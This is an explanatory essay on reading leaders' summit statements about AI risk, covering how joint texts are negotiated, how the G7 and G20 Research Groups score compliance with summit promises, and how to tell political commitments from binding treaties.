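# What to expect from leaders' summit statements on AI risk, and how to judge whether they have substance

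## What leaders issue after a summit, and how it gets written

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. It included three sentences on AI alongside items on coal purchases and tariff cuts, and The Korea Times reprinted the three sentences in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first set up a dialogue between the two governments on risks and benefits, the second promised another round of talks by November, and the third announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI since 2026. The White House did not explain what an incident is, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China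 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would call for the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

A summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, and it usually ends with a written statement. Since 2023, many of these statements have dealt with the dangers of AI, in language that ranges from general concern to fairly precise promises. Readers have to judge from the text whether a promise matters, months or years before the results come in. It helps to know first what kind of document it is and who had to agree to the wording.

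### The kinds of text

The least a summit can produce is a readout, which is one government's account of the meeting that the other side has not agreed to. Officials write it quickly and choose what to leave out. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, both governments put formal channels for managing trade first but differed on the details of commercial deals, geopolitics and export controls for rare earths, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government explicitly mentioned the contest over technology. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, who compared the two accounts closely, concluded that they did not mean the same thing by it.

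A fact sheet is one government's list of what it says a meeting achieved. It is as one-sided as a readout, but its items are specific enough for the other government to contradict, so inventing them is risky. In September, the day after the White House published its fact sheet, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarised the Chinese government's list. The White House reported that both leaders agreed Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while in the Chinese version Iran should keep its commitment not to develop one. The White House also listed Chinese imports of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Xinhua's summary included two giant pandas but not the coal.

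The two lists use almost the same words on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the sentences side by side. The Chinese government wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI", although the White House had announced that the leaders agreed on the new term. Such a close match probably means that officials settled the wording beforehand. On that evidence, the AI promise has firmer agreement behind it than the coal promise, even if it contains less.

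The chair's summary comes next. In it, the host states in its own name what it thinks the meeting concluded, so no guest has to defend it afterwards. Hosts use it when leaders can't agree on a common text. When Canada hosted the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in June 2025, it issued a chair's summary instead of the usual long communiqué, and the leaders jointly adopted only a few short statements on single subjects, including one on AI.

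Every government that issues a joint statement, also called a communiqué or declaration, has agreed to its exact wording. Critics at home and abroad can therefore quote any line back at any of those governments.

A non-binding memorandum usually gives more practical detail. Ministries or armed forces tend to sign it, and they have to settle things that leaders can leave open, such as which office answers the phone and how much warning it gives. In September, Xinhua reported that the Chinese and American militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The incident channel for AI would need a similar memorandum before anyone could use it.

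The treaty is at the far end of the range, because its parties intend international law to govern their promises. Treaties often take years to negotiate, and many countries require their parliament's approval before one takes effect. Leaders at a summit can therefore start negotiations on a treaty or sign a finished one, but they can hardly write one there.

### How a joint statement gets written

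Officials called sherpas, after the Himalayan guides, negotiate the joint statement on their leaders' behalf. Коммерсантъ's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) describes them as the leaders' personal representatives. Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, runs a department in the president's administration. Because sherpas speak for the leader, they can give way on energy to gain something on trade, which an official from either ministry could not easily do.

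The G20, a group of the world's large economies, is a current example. The United States holds its 2026 presidency, and the group's leaders are to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The host has the most say at the beginning, when it sets the agenda, chooses which preparatory meetings take place and writes the first draft. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was hollowing out the agenda. Agafonov used milder terms in РИА Новости's *США обеспечили учет предложений России по проектам итоговых документов G20* (2026), saying that the Americans were returning to the group's origins and had cut some of what had been added since. He also said that they had given Russia's proposals fair consideration in the drafts.

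Below the sherpas, specialist groups work out the passages on their own subjects. Вести.ru's *Шерпа* gives the example of energy, where Agafonov was satisfied with wording that covers all energy sources without favouring any. The sherpas then go through the text in rounds. They met in Washington on 29 and 30 June, as announced in Ведомости's *Россия примет участие во встрече шерп в G20 в Вашингтоне* (2026), and discussed a draft declaration there at the start of October. Карпенко's *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США* (2026) reports that by 7 November a Russian deputy foreign minister had said that work to agree the text was in full swing.

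Negotiators put square brackets around any wording still in dispute. Suppose the host proposes that members "will" test powerful AI systems before release, and another government would rather they "consider" testing them. The draft keeps both verbs in brackets until one side gives way or someone suggests a verb both accept. Sherpas settle the easy disputes first, so the brackets left near the end show fairly well where the real disagreements are.

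As of 4 December, G20 members still disagreed about trade in their draft declaration. Marat Berdyev, the Russian ambassador who handles G20 affairs, called the draft advanced but said some sections were still in dispute, as РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) reports. According to Life.ru's *Последний раунд перед Майами* (2026), which cites the newspaper *Izvestia*, Washington wants the declaration to legitimise one-sided trade restrictions against countries that it accuses of using forced labour or of using subsidies to build excess factory capacity. It also wants to revise most-favoured-nation treatment, the rule that a member of the World Trade Organization must offer all other members the same terms. Other G20 members are against it, according to the original *Izvestia* report, *Заключить контакт* (Базанов and Костина, 2026). The sherpas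 have one more round of talks, on 11 and 12 December, to resolve the dispute.

All of this reaches the public through Russian officials and newspapers, and Moscow likes to appear as the side with solutions. American negotiators would surely describe their aims differently. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the two sides disagree over trade, and roughly what about.

The G20 takes no votes. It adopts a text only when no member objects, so each member can veto any word. On each subject, the wording can be no stronger than what the least willing member will accept. If nineteen governments would promise to test AI systems and one would promise only to discuss testing, the declaration will contain a promise to discuss testing.

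Governments do move their limits, depending on what they stand to lose if there is no text at all. A host that wants a success will usually accept more than a guest that would not mind a failure. Governments also trade across subjects, accepting a weak paragraph on one for a strong one on another. But the rule favours whatever the group has agreed before. In the trade dispute, the United States is asking for a change, and those who prefer the existing trade rule need only keep refusing. Governments usually settle such disputes by reusing a sentence from an earlier declaration or writing a new one vague enough for both sides to read as they please.

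Leaders can issue a joint statement even when one member objects, and a reader can spot signs of the disagreement. In Hamburg in 2017, the G20 took note of the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and recorded separately that the other members still supported the agreement. In Bali in 2022, the leaders wrote that "most members" condemned the war in Ukraine. In Johannesburg in November 2025, the summit adopted a declaration over the objections of the United States, which had stayed away.

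### What the leaders themselves add

Most of the text is finished by the time the leaders arrive. They are left with the few passages that their sherpas had no authority to concede.

That authority sets them apart from ministers. A trade ministry may want to sell advanced chips to a rival while the defence ministry wants to stop the sale. Neither can overrule the other, but the head of government can overrule either. Leaders can also take steps that officials are afraid to take. After Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2023, their armed forces resumed talks that Beijing had broken off the year before. Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted this among the results that the White House valued most. The meeting carried some political risk for Biden because hostility to China was high in both American parties, and a leader who has taken such a risk in public has a reason to see that something comes of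 it.

An upcoming leaders' meeting also gives officials a deadline for their own work. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to have their governments talk about AI. By July, officials were planning to hold those talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They met the weekend before the visit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September. Berkowitz adds that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on creating the incident channel at the talks.

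This is also why a two-day meeting so rarely produces a new policy. If twenty leaders speak for five minutes each, a single round of speeches takes an hour and forty minutes, before anyone has replied. A new policy needs money, legal advice and often a vote in parliament, which leaders can't arrange at the meeting. Meetings between two leaders generally don't do much better. The Beijing summit in May resulted in few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*. When something in a summit text looks new, officials have probably been working on it for months.

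### Leaders' meetings that dealt with AI

These are the main ones from 2023 to December 2026. At the special AI summits, ministers often sat in for their leaders.

- **19–21 May 2023, Hiroshima:** the G7 starts a process on rules for advanced AI.
- **9–10 September 2023, New Delhi:** the G20 includes a passage on AI in its declaration.
- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England:** the first international AI summit, on safety.
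- **15 November 2023, Woodside, California:** Biden and Xi agree on government talks about AI.
- **21–22 May 2024, Seoul:** the second AI summit, with an online session for leaders.
- **13–15 June 2024, Apulia, Italy:** the G7 discusses AI with Pope Francis.
- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **18–19 November 2024, Rio de Janeiro:** the G20 returns to AI in its declaration.
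- **10–11 February 2025, Paris:** the third AI summit; the United States and Britain do not sign its statement.
- **15–17 June 2025, Kananaskis, Canada:** the G7 adopts a statement on AI and prosperity.
- **31 October–1 November 2025, Gyeongju, South Korea:** leaders of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, adopt an AI initiative.
- **22–23 November 2025, Johannesburg:** the G20 addresses AI in the declaration that Washington opposed.
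- **February 2026, New Delhi:** the fourth AI summit.
- **14–15 May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi agree on a dialogue about AI.
- **24 September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi agree on the incident channel.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** China hosts APEC, in the month set for the next US-China talks on AI.
- **14–15 December 2026, Miami:** the G20, still to come on 5 December, with "super intelligence" among the themes on the cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

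## Forming an expectation from how past summit promises were kept

To guess what will come of the Miami declaration, readers can start with what came of earlier ones. Analysts in the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, many of them students and other volunteers, pick out the promises in each summit's text and then look for evidence that governments kept them. The G7 team has reported every year since 1996, and the G20 team has followed the G20 leaders since their first summit in 2008.

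Summits usually score between 70% and 95%, much higher than most people would expect of politicians. A reader needs to know what went into such a figure before relying on it.

### How the Toronto teams score a promise

Both teams follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first decide which sentences of a summit text are commitments. To count, a sentence must deal with one distinct action or goal, be precise enough to check, bind the members politically, concern the future, and commit the members themselves rather than others.

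Whether a sentence counts as a commitment depends largely on its verb. "Will", "commit" and "agree" normally make it one, "welcome" and "note" don't, and "encourage" and "support" may or may not, depending on the context. A promise to continue something governments already do also counts, on the theory that it might otherwise lapse.

If an AI declaration said "We recognize the importance of safe AI", Toronto's analysts would not count it as a commitment. They also would not count "AI companies should test their systems", because the leaders are telling someone else what to do. They would count "We will test powerful AI systems before release" as one commitment. They would count "We will reduce the risks of AI through testing and through sharing reports of incidents" as two, because it names two separate actions that serve one goal.

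A long declaration can yield well over a hundred commitments in this way, far more than volunteers can follow. The teams choose a few priorities and check what each member did about them between the end of one summit and the start of the next, usually about a year. If a promise has a later deadline, they work out a year's share. For example, a pledge made in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025 becomes $20 billion for the first year, which they divide among the members by size of economy.

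Each member then gets one of three marks for each promise. Full or nearly full compliance earns +1. A government gets 0 if it has started the work but not finished it, or if something outside the executive's control has held it up. It gets −1 for doing nothing or for doing the opposite of what it promised. Analysts also give −1 when they search and find no evidence at all.

The average of these marks lies between −1 and +1. To turn it into a percentage, the teams add 1 and divide by 2.

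Suppose 20 governments promise to open a national office for testing AI. A year later, 12 have opened one, 6 have announced one and are still hiring, and 2 have done nothing. With marks of +1, 0 and −1 for these outcomes, the total is 12 + 0 − 2 = 10, and dividing by 20 gives an average of +0.5. Adding 1 and halving converts this to 75%.

Only 60% of the governments kept their promise, although the score is 75%. The score would also be 75% if ten offices were open and ten half-finished, or if fifteen were open and five governments had done nothing. If all 20 governments had announced an office and none had opened one, the score would still be 50%.

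### The latest scores, and those for AI

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the latest G7 compliance score, which is +0.61, or 80%, for the leaders' meeting of June 2025. The previous four summits each scored 90% or more. Among the members, the European Union scored highest, at 95%, followed by Canada, the host, at 93%. France and the United States each scored 73%, and Japan scored 65%.

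The G20 does somewhat worse. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) scored compliance with the promises made in Rio at +0.40, or 70%, close to the long-run average of 71% reported by the G20 Research Group. Brazil (the host) and the European Union scored highest, at 92%, and the United States scored lowest, at 27%.

The change of president probably explains much of that American score. Biden agreed to the Rio text in November 2024, and Trump, who wanted little of what was in it, took office two months later. The United States did much better on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump's government had accepted. The comparison is rough because the two sets of promises cover different subjects. Still, anyone forecasting whether a promise will be kept should check whether the leader who made it will still be in office to carry it out.

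Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored two Kananaskis promises on AI. One was to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and the other was to use AI in building secure and affordable energy systems. Both got 88%, and neither is about the dangers of AI. The closest among the scored Rio promises was one to work with digital platforms on their transparency, which got 79%.

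A longer series covers digital subjects as a whole. Scott reports in *G7 France*, a volume of essays for the 2026 Evian summit, that G7 members averaged 74% on 22 promises about AI, digital technology and quantum computing, against 78% for all subjects. But Scott's separate averages for the eight members work out at about 77%, so the real difference may be close to zero. The yearly figures range from 72% in 2019 to 100% in 2000.

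Leaders are making such promises much faster than anyone can check them. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counted a record 70 at Kananaskis, just over two-thirds of them on AI. The two scores of 88% therefore cover two of the roughly 47 AI promises.

### Why the first study found so much less

The Toronto method grew out of work by two economists, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), they identified about 200 measurable economic promises in the declarations of the first fifteen G7 summits and gave the governments an overall score of about 0.32. People often describe this as compliance of just under a third, which looks very low next to Toronto's 80%.

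Part of the gap comes from comparing numbers on different scales. Von Furstenberg and Daniels also gave negative marks when things went the wrong way, so their 0.32 is comparable to Toronto's +0.61, not its 80%. Toronto's formula converts 0.32 to 66%, which narrows the gap from nearly 50 percentage points to 14.

The economists von Furstenberg and Daniels also set a harder test. Many of the early promises concerned results such as lower inflation or faster growth, and they looked at whether those results came about. A government could raise interest rates as promised and still miss its inflation target because the price of oil had doubled. Toronto's analysts mostly score what the government itself did, such as passing a law, setting aside money or opening an office. On AI, a promise to set up a unit against AI-assisted fraud would be far easier to keep than a promise that fewer people will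 fall victim to it.

The promises have changed too. At the first G7 summit, in 1975, leaders made 15 commitments, and the Global Governance Program counts 93% of them as ambitious, meaning that governments promised to do more than before. In 1996 leaders made 128 commitments, and about half were ambitious.

Governments may also have become better at keeping their summit promises. The G7's average compliance on trade was 52% for 1975 to 2003 and 78% for 2004 to 2024, according to *G7 France*. It is hard to say how much of that rise comes from governments doing more of what they promised and how much from the changes in promises and scoring.

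The ranking of countries by how well they keep their promises has hardly changed. Von Furstenberg and Daniels found Britain and Canada the most reliable of the seven countries, and the United States and France the least. In the Kananaskis scores, Canada and Britain again lead the individual countries, while France and the United States are ahead of only Japan. A forecaster may therefore learn more from a country's own record than from the group's average.

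### What a high score can hide

The teams score only a few of the promises, including 20 of 148 from Kananaskis and 13 of 174 from Rio. Between 1996 and 2011 the G7 team, then called the G8 Research Group, scored 313 of 2,875 promises, or about 11%, and their average score was 75.5%.

The teams choose which promises to score. A small sample would do little harm if they drew it at random. Their first criterion is importance, and the selection has to cover the summit's main themes. After that, the Global Governance Program lets analysts prefer promises that governments can fulfil within a year, that have reliable public information, and that are easy to write scoring rules for. These preferences are sensible for volunteers with a deadline, but they probably raise the average score, since governments are more likely to keep a promise in time if it can be fulfilled within a year.

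The Global Governance Program ranks the steps a government can take to keep a promise from shallow to deep: having an official mention it in public, sending someone to a meeting, spending money, hiring staff, changing the law and enforcing that law. Analysts decide for each promise how many of these steps a government must take to earn a +1. If the promise was only to "support" something, a few speeches and a modest grant can count for a lot toward that score.

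Two results from Kananaskis illustrate this. The leaders reiterated their commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East, and scored 81%, although the period began with Israel and Iran at war. Their promise to develop a roadmap, with minimum criteria, for a critical minerals market that meets agreed standards scored 31%, the lowest of the twenty. It is much easier to check whether a roadmap with criteria exists than to show that a government has failed to be committed to peace.

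The scores also don't measure whether the promise made a difference. Under Toronto's rules, a government that does what it promised by chance, or for its own reasons, can still get full marks. For example, a country that had already passed a law on AI testing, due to take effect the spring after the summit, could promise at the summit to begin testing and score +1 once the law took effect.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom turned this into a general argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that governments keep most of their international agreements, even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and his colleagues replied that governments may keep agreements because the agreements require so little. They used the term "depth" for how far an agreement makes a government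 depart from what it would have done otherwise.

They argue that the deeper an agreement is, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it. Suppose two countries agree to slow their most advanced AI projects by a week. Neither gains much by breaking the deal, so both will probably keep it. If they agree to slow down by two years, a country that secretly carries on may gain a decisive lead. Governments that can't arrange strong enough punishment will tend to sign only shallow agreements, which they then keep. In that case, we would expect a high rate of compliance, but it would be almost no evidence of whether governments could keep a deep agreement.

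### Toronto's replies

The Toronto researchers give several answers. The simplest is that leaders would not spend so much time on these texts, and risk their reputations on them, if they did not intend to carry them out. This is a fair point, but leaders also benefit as soon as they announce an agreement, whether or not they later carry it out.

John Kirton, who directs the research, gives a better answer in a chapter he added to the manual in March 2026. If easy promises explained the high scores, ambitious ones should score lower. Kirton sorted promises by their verbs, counting those to "adopt", "implement" or "build" as ambitious and those to "continue", "reaffirm" or "explore all options" as less ambitious. Of the 21 scored promises from the 1996 summit, the ambitious ones averaged 78% and the rest 60%. For the 20 from Kananaskis, the chapter's figures at the halfway stage are 78% and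 35%.

That 35% understates compliance with the unambitious promises, because Kirton halved their marks to give them less credit in a single overall score. Their actual compliance was about 70%. Averaging twelve promises at 78% with eight at 70% gives 75%, which matches the published halfway score. So the gap between the two groups at Kananaskis was about 8 points, not 43.

Even 8 points in that direction counts against the idea that easy promises explain everything. But verbs are a poor measure of depth. A government that already tests AI systems can promise to "implement" testing without changing anything. Causation could also run the other way, if governments choose strong verbs for what they have already decided to do. The minerals roadmap, which the G7 had so much trouble with, would count as unambitious on Kirton's list because "develop a roadmap" is one of the weak phrases.

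In *G7 France*, Kulik found that the least-kept G7 promises on gender equality lacked specifics and supported equality only in broad terms. Promises with some detail on how to carry them out averaged 76% compliance, and those without it averaged 73%. Compliance was highest for promises that included a target, a G7 body in charge, a legal instrument or a sum of money. The three-point difference is small, but vague promises do not appear to score higher simply for being vague.

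*Raising Compliance with G20 Commitments* singles out two measures that might plausibly help members keep their commitments: more binding wording, and a meeting of the ministers responsible for the subject of the commitment. So if leaders make a promise on AI and nobody has scheduled a meeting of digital ministers to follow it up, that's a reason to expect less from it.

The scores give a fair idea of how often a government will, within a year, do something it can point to, and of which governments are slower than others. They are a poor guide to whether a promise will make a government do what it otherwise wouldn't, so a reader who applies Toronto's 80% to a promise to halt dangerous AI training will be far too hopeful.

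### Do promises bind governments, or pick out the willing ones?

Economists and political scientists have argued over a sharper version of this problem, using a treaty for which good data exist. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade or run several exchange rates at once.

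Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared governments that had accepted these duties with governments that had not. Those that had accepted them were less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for economic differences. They also complied more when other countries in their region did. Simmons concluded that the commitment itself deterred governments from imposing restrictions, because breaking it would damage their reputation with investors and other governments.

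Jana von Stein (2005) disputed this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* Governments choose whether to accept Article VIII, and the Fund encouraged them to remove their restrictions before they did, so those that signed were largely ready to comply anyway. When von Stein used a statistical model that accounted for this choice, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. On this view, governments that sign comply more than those that don't mostly because of differences that existed before they signed.

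Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They matched governments that had signed with similar ones that had not, and still found that signing made a difference. The disagreement is about how to account for willingness, which nobody can observe directly. Matching works if measurable factors, such as reserves and trade, capture most of it. Von Stein's correction does not need that, but it depends on hard-to-test assumptions about how the unmeasured part behaves.

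Who is right matters less to a forecaster than to someone deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, who needs to know if it will change behaviour. Even if signing merely picks out the governments that were already willing, a signature is still good evidence of willingness, provided that the unwilling stay away. Many of them did stay away from Article VIII, but hardly any government has a reason to stay away from a summit declaration on AI, so signing one is weaker evidence.

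### How far one promise should move an expectation

James Fearon (1997) described two ways for a leader to make a promise believable in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. The first is to sink costs, which means spending money now, whatever happens later. A government that builds and staffs a large AI testing centre has spent the money even if it then ignores the results. The second is for leaders to tie their hands, so that backing down later would harm them politically. A prime minister who announces on television the date on which foreign inspectors will enter the country's data centres will face criticism from the opposition if the inspectors don't come.

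Both acts separate governments that mean their promises from those that don't, because an insincere government would rather avoid the sacrifice. Signing a declaration that requires nothing specific involves no such sacrifice, so sincere and insincere governments will both sign.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. It uses three probabilities: how likely it seemed, before the news, that the government would act; how likely a government that means to act would be to sign; and how likely one that doesn't mean to act would be to sign anyway. The figures here are invented.

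Suppose that 20 of 100 governments will take serious action on AI risk and 80 will not. Before the summit, the chance that any given government will act is 20%. The summit then produces a general statement of concern. Of the 20 governments that will act, 95% sign it (19), and so do 70% of the other 80 (56). Of the 75 signatories, 19 will act, or about 25%. A government's signature therefore raises the chance that it will act by about 5 percentage points.

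Now suppose the text commits each signatory to admit inspectors. Some sincere governments will hesitate, perhaps for fear of losing commercial secrets, so 16 of the 20 (80%) sign. Only 8 of the other 80 (10%) will take the risk. Of the 24 governments that sign, 16 will act, or about 67%. Although fewer governments sign, a signature is much stronger evidence that a government will act.

In symbols, with A for "the government means to act" and S for "it signs":

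P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given not A) × P(not A)]

For the general statement, the probability that a signatory means to act is 0.95 × 0.20 ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.25. The ratio between the two signing rates determines how far signing raises this probability above the initial 0.20. A government that means to act is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, times as likely to sign the general statement as one that doesn't. For the statement with inspectors, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8.

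The starting point matters as well, as the same signing rates show when applied to governments with different records.

| Chance of action before the summit | After signing a general statement | After signing a text with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 58% | 89% |

A government with a poor record of keeping its promises is still doubtful to keep a new one, even after it has agreed to inspectors. A general statement changes the figure by at most about 8 points, whatever the starting figure.

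A government's refusal to sign can be stronger evidence of whether it will act than a signature. In the first example, 25 governments stay out of the general statement, and only one of them intends to act, so the chance of action for a government that refuses drops from 20% to 4%. This holds only if governments that intend to act are less likely to refuse than the others. A government might stay out because it thinks the text is too weak, so the reader should look at its reasons before lowering the figure.

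After a government signs one general statement, signing more adds almost no evidence that it will act, because a government that signed the first without meaning it will very likely sign the second and third too. Counting three signatures as separate evidence would overstate the chance of action by raising it from 20% to about 38%.

Nobody knows the true signing rates for AI declarations, and two reasonable people could choose rather different ones. The exercise is useful because it makes the reader ask whether a government that intended to do nothing would also have signed. For most summit texts it would have, so signing should barely change the reader's expectation.

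### How forecasts of AI outcomes have fared

On 22 September 2026, before that month's meeting between Trump and Xi, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible. The next day Goddard (2026), in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, relayed Politico's advice not to expect a grand bargain. A former Trump administration official had also told Politico that there was no AI deal to be had and that there might never be one.

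The leaders agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), so Campbell's forecast did well on both counts. Politico was right about the grand bargain. The former official was right only if "deal" means a limit on AI development and excludes an agreement to talk and to warn each other.

None of them deserves much credit for ruling out a grand bargain, because a forecaster who had done so before every leaders' meeting since 2023 would have been right each time. It was harder to predict whether the two governments would agree on an incident channel. The best clue was that Bessent had concentrated on this in the talks the weekend before Xi arrived. Most of a summit text is finished before the leaders sit down, so reports from the preparatory talks will often be more useful than opinions about the leaders.

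These predictions also came without numbers, so it's difficult to judge how good they were. "Unlikely" can mean 5% to one reader and 35% to another. Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Someone who had given the incident channel a 90% chance would have scored 0.01, and someone who had given it 30% would have scored 0.49. A few dozen such forecasts would show who knows something about summits, but numerical forecasts of what a summit will produce on AI are hard to find.

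Kirton publishes forecasts for whole summits and later judges how they went. Kirton's forecast for the Evian summit, *Promising but Precarious Prospects for the G7’s Evian Summit* (March 2026), was hopeful with reservations, and the later assessment, *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance* (July 2026), was favourable. The two broadly matched, but Kirton was judging Kirton's own forecast, and a grade for an entire summit doesn't show how its AI promises turned out.

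It is more useful to forecast whether leaders will keep their promises. Straight after the Johannesburg summit of November 2025, *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) gave the meeting itself a B, the average grade for G20 summits. On delivery, the G20 Research Group pointed out that very few of the promises required governments to monitor and report on their progress, and very few were on subjects that Trump likes. But compliance with the Rio promises had still come close to the long-run average, so the group thought the other members could again make up for the United States doing far less. A compliance score can later show whether they did.

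*Using Predictive Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency of G7 and G20* (2024) applies machine learning to summit commitments to look for what would make governments keep more of them. Any model trained on Toronto's scores can at best predict those scores, in which small steps earn generous marks.

Before 14 December, a reader could write down two probabilities for Miami. The first is the chance that the declaration will contain a sentence on super intelligence that would pass Toronto's five tests. The second is the chance that, by the end of 2027, that sentence will have led at least one large G20 member to spend money, change a law or admit an inspector. The first should be considerably higher than the second.

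## Telling a statement about managing risk from a binding commitment

Suppose the Miami declaration contains the sentence "We will share information about serious incidents involving super intelligence." Toronto's analysts would count it as a commitment and could score every member on it a year later. But if one government hid an incident, the others would have no legal claim against it, because the leaders' promise would be only political.

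Nearly all summit declarations are political statements, not legally binding ones. A reader should still check, because a document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled, over Bahrain's objection, that minutes signed by its foreign minister were a binding international agreement.

### What makes a text binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A communiqué or a set of minutes can therefore be a treaty, but only if the parties intend international law to govern their promises, so that breaking them would be a legal wrong.

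Governments may later disagree about what they intended, so judges look for intent in the text and the circumstances in which the parties wrote it. The best-known example is the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). Both countries claimed the Hawar Islands, and the king of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. During a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes of their talks. The minutes gave the king until May 1991 to find a solution, after which the parties could take the dispute to the Court. He did not find one, and Qatar went to the Court that July.

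Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was committing the country to a legal agreement, and that the constitution would not have let him, because treaties about territory first needed a law. The Court declined to consider what either minister had privately intended. The minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, so they were more than a summary of a discussion. A minister who signs such a text can't say afterwards that it was merely a political understanding. The judges held by 15 votes to 1 that the minutes were an international agreement. Judge Oda dissented. According to the Court's summary, he thought nothing in the documents allowed Qatar to bring the case alone.

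The Court had already considered a summit communiqué in 1978. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had met in Brussels three years earlier and announced that the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. The judges knew of no rule that would prevent a joint communiqué from being a treaty, but they decided that these two leaders had not committed themselves to letting either side bring the case alone.

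Both cases were about a promise to go to court, and a judge can easily tell whether a government has kept such a promise. Most summit language on AI is much vaguer. The American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), treat vagueness as evidence that the parties did not mean to be bound. Their example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is too general to be a legal duty. But according to the same rules, two articles of the United Nations Charter are just as general and still create legal obligations, because the parties intended them to.

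The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, is working on guidance about non-binding agreements. Fife (2026) reported on 5 June that the commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. Commission members have also discussed how to deal with the indicators that distinguish such agreements from treaties. For now, the most practical help is the advice governments give their own negotiators.

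### What the wording gives away

Governments that want to avoid Bahrain's surprise use one vocabulary for treaties and another for everything else. The US State Department's long-standing *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* identifies terms for negotiators to avoid, and a table published by the Council of Europe pairs treaty terms with their non-binding equivalents. These pairs are the most useful for reading summit texts.

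| In a treaty | In a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| parties | participants |
| shall | will, should, intend to, expect to |
| agree, undertake | decide, carry out |
| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into operation |
| done at | signed at |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation in the field of conflict resolution*, concluded with Qatar, uses the wording in the right-hand column. The two governments are "participants" and "express their understanding".

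"Commitments" is also in the right-hand column. Leaders use the word to sound firm, but a lawyer may have chosen it because it is weaker than "obligations".

The word "will" causes the most trouble. In British practice it is the usual non-binding substitute for "shall". The State Department warns that for the United States "will" does not show that a promise is non-binding, and recommends leaving it out of non-binding texts. So the invented Miami sentence, "We will share information", would count as a commitment in Toronto and look non-binding to a British lawyer, while an American lawyer would want to read the rest of the document before deciding.

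The rest of the document usually makes clear whether it is binding. Some non-binding texts include a sentence denying any legal effect, as the State Department suggests. Treaties normally end with clauses on how states join, how many must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and how a member can leave. If a summit declaration ends with only thanks to the host, readers can be fairly confident that it is political rather than legally binding.

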